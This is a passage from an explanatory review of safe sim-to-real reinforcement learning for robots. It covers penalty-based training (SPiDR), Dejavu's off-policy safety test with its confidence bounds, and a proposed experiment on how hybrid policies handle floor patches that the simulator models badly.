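To test whether a stricter limit would be enough, As and colleagues lowered the car's limit during training, in one case to zero, without adding the disagreement penalty. The resulting policies had a lower real cost but still exceeded the original limit. They argue that a uniform margin is too strict where the simulators are reliable. The test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because with a limit of zero the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the limit.

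Another experiment, in a simulated version of the car task, widened the range of throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9. Domain randomization still broke the safety limit. The training simulator left out tyre forces, which no throttle setting can reproduce. SPiDR met the limit in this task, so it can work even when the simulators share an error, though this isn't guaranteed.

The penalty weight λ also has to be chosen. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value on the real robot and lowering it until the real cost is close to the limit. The first run is safe if the initial value is large enough, but choosing that value requires some knowledge of how wrong the simulator is.

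A log could supply some of that knowledge. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) uses real data to estimate a compact description of the real system, and proves a bound of the form

real cost ≤ d + L · error in the estimated description

L is the rate at which the expected cost changes with the description. More real data reduces the error and so shrinks the possible violation. With little data, the policy may exceed the limit by an amount that depends on a constant the developer doesn't know.

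### Testing a policy before it runs

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use real data to decide whether a policy may run at all. Their method, Dejavu, assumes that a safe policy already controls the real system. A candidate trains in the simulator, and Dejavu estimates its real cost from the safe policy's recorded runs:

estimated cost = average over recorded runs of the sum over steps of γ^t · weight · cost at step t

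The weight is the candidate's probability of taking the recorded actions up to that step, divided by the safe policy's probability of taking them. Unlike the dynamics ratio, it requires no classifiers, because both policies' probabilities are known. The formula doesn't use the simulator, so a bad simulator produces worse candidates but can't make an unsafe candidate look safe.

Suppose the safe policy takes the ramp 10% of the time and the candidate would take it 50% of the time, so each recorded ramp attempt has a weight of 5. If the robot tipped over in 2 of 100 recorded runs, both on the ramp, the candidate's estimated cost is 2 · 5/100 = 0.10. This is twice the limit of 0.05, so Dejavu rejects the candidate, even though the simulator's estimate is 0.01.

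To allow for chance, Dejavu compares the limit with an upper confidence bound instead of the estimate. The bound remains valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as a candidate passes. Dejavu also spreads the permitted risk of error over an unlimited series of tests, allotting half of it first, then a sixth, then a twelfth, and so on. In the experiments, the chance of ever running an unsafe policy was at most 10%, with 7.5% allowed for the tests and 2.5% for the initial policy.

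If the safe policy never takes the ramp, the recorded runs contain no ramp accidents, and a candidate that takes it half the time gets an estimated cost of zero. But the weights then average 0.5 instead of 1, because half of the candidate's behaviour is missing from the data. The guarantee assumes that the data covers all of the candidate's behaviour and that no weight exceeds a known cap. Tangri and Calliess use the average weight to check these assumptions, since breaking them makes candidates look safer than they are.

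The weights multiply from step to step, so they can become enormous over a long run. Candidate policies therefore have to stay close to the policy they replace, and improvement is gradual. H2O avoids such large weights by correcting one step at a time.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, with 20 training runs each: a HalfCheetah with a speed limit, a robot that has to avoid hazards on its way to a goal, and a small frozen lake with icy tiles. They deliberately made each training simulator too optimistic. CPO, which trained directly in the environment that stood in for the real world, got the most reward but often ran policies that exceeded the cost limit. SPiDR stayed safe but got less reward than Dejavu, and its penalty had to be tuned for each task. An older testing method was safe but hardly improved on the initial policy.

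Dejavu stayed within its guarantee on all three tasks. But even 20 runs without a violation would be consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 14%, so the proof supports the 10% figure more strongly than the experiments do.

Dejavu also needs far more real data than the robot trials had. Its budget was 10 million real steps on two of the tasks, which would take about 14 hours at the balancing robot's 200 steps per second. Logs recorded by a person are also a problem, because nobody knows the exact probability with which the person chose each action. The test data must not influence the candidate, so a developer using H2O would have to keep part of the log out of training.

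### A direct test of caution

None of these trials measured whether a hybrid policy avoids the places where its simulator is wrong, or how it behaves once it is there. A test could use a simulated walking robot with a choice of two routes. The shorter one crosses a patch of floor that always has normal grip in the imperfect simulator. In the environment that stands in for reality, the patch is either slippery or normal. Researchers would keep the simulator the same and change only the real floor and the log:

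| Patch in the log | Real floor | What the visit rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Well covered | Slippery | Avoidance of a known simulator error |
| Well covered | Normal | Willingness to use an accurate simulator |
| Missing | Slippery or normal | What the method does without evidence |

The last row needs only one set of policies, because a log with no data from the patch is the same for both floors. Researchers could still run those policies on both floors to measure how much trusting the simulator would hurt performance.

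The measure for each method would be the share of real episodes in which the robot enters the patch. The comparison would include H2O+ and three versions of H2O, with the normal penalty, a uniform penalty and no penalty. A policy trained only in the simulator would show how attractive the shortcut looks without a correction.

A purely offline control, such as IQL trained on the same log, is essential because a policy can learn to avoid the slippery patch from the log alone if it contains many falls there. Suppose H2O enters the patch in 5% of episodes and the offline policy in 6%, but when the same area has a normal floor, H2O enters it in 80% and the offline policy in 30%. H2O would then have barely improved avoidance, but it would have made much better use of the simulator where the simulator was right.

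To test behaviour inside the patch, researchers would start every method there from the same set of varied positions and speeds, then count falls and measure how long the robot takes to get off the patch. A reference policy trained on the real floor would show which starting states allow recovery. If H2O rarely enters the patch but falls more often than the offline control after a forced start, it has learned to avoid the patch but not to handle it. Researchers would also compare each starting state's predicted value with the return that follows, to test whether the method gives badly simulated states low values.

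Each training run produces a different policy, so the number of runs matters as well as the number of episodes. With 20 runs and 100 forced starts per run, researchers could see whether falls are spread evenly across policies or come from a few bad ones. Even a policy that never falls in 100 starts could have a true fall rate of up to 3%.

The forced-start test could also work on a real balancing robot. Researchers could program the motor controller to ignore torques below a chosen threshold, creating a dead zone of known size that the simulator lacks. They would release the robot from a set of tilt angles, with a tether to catch it, and compare hybrid and offline policies as the dead zone grows. Visit rates would be of little use in this test because the robot can't balance without passing through small torques.
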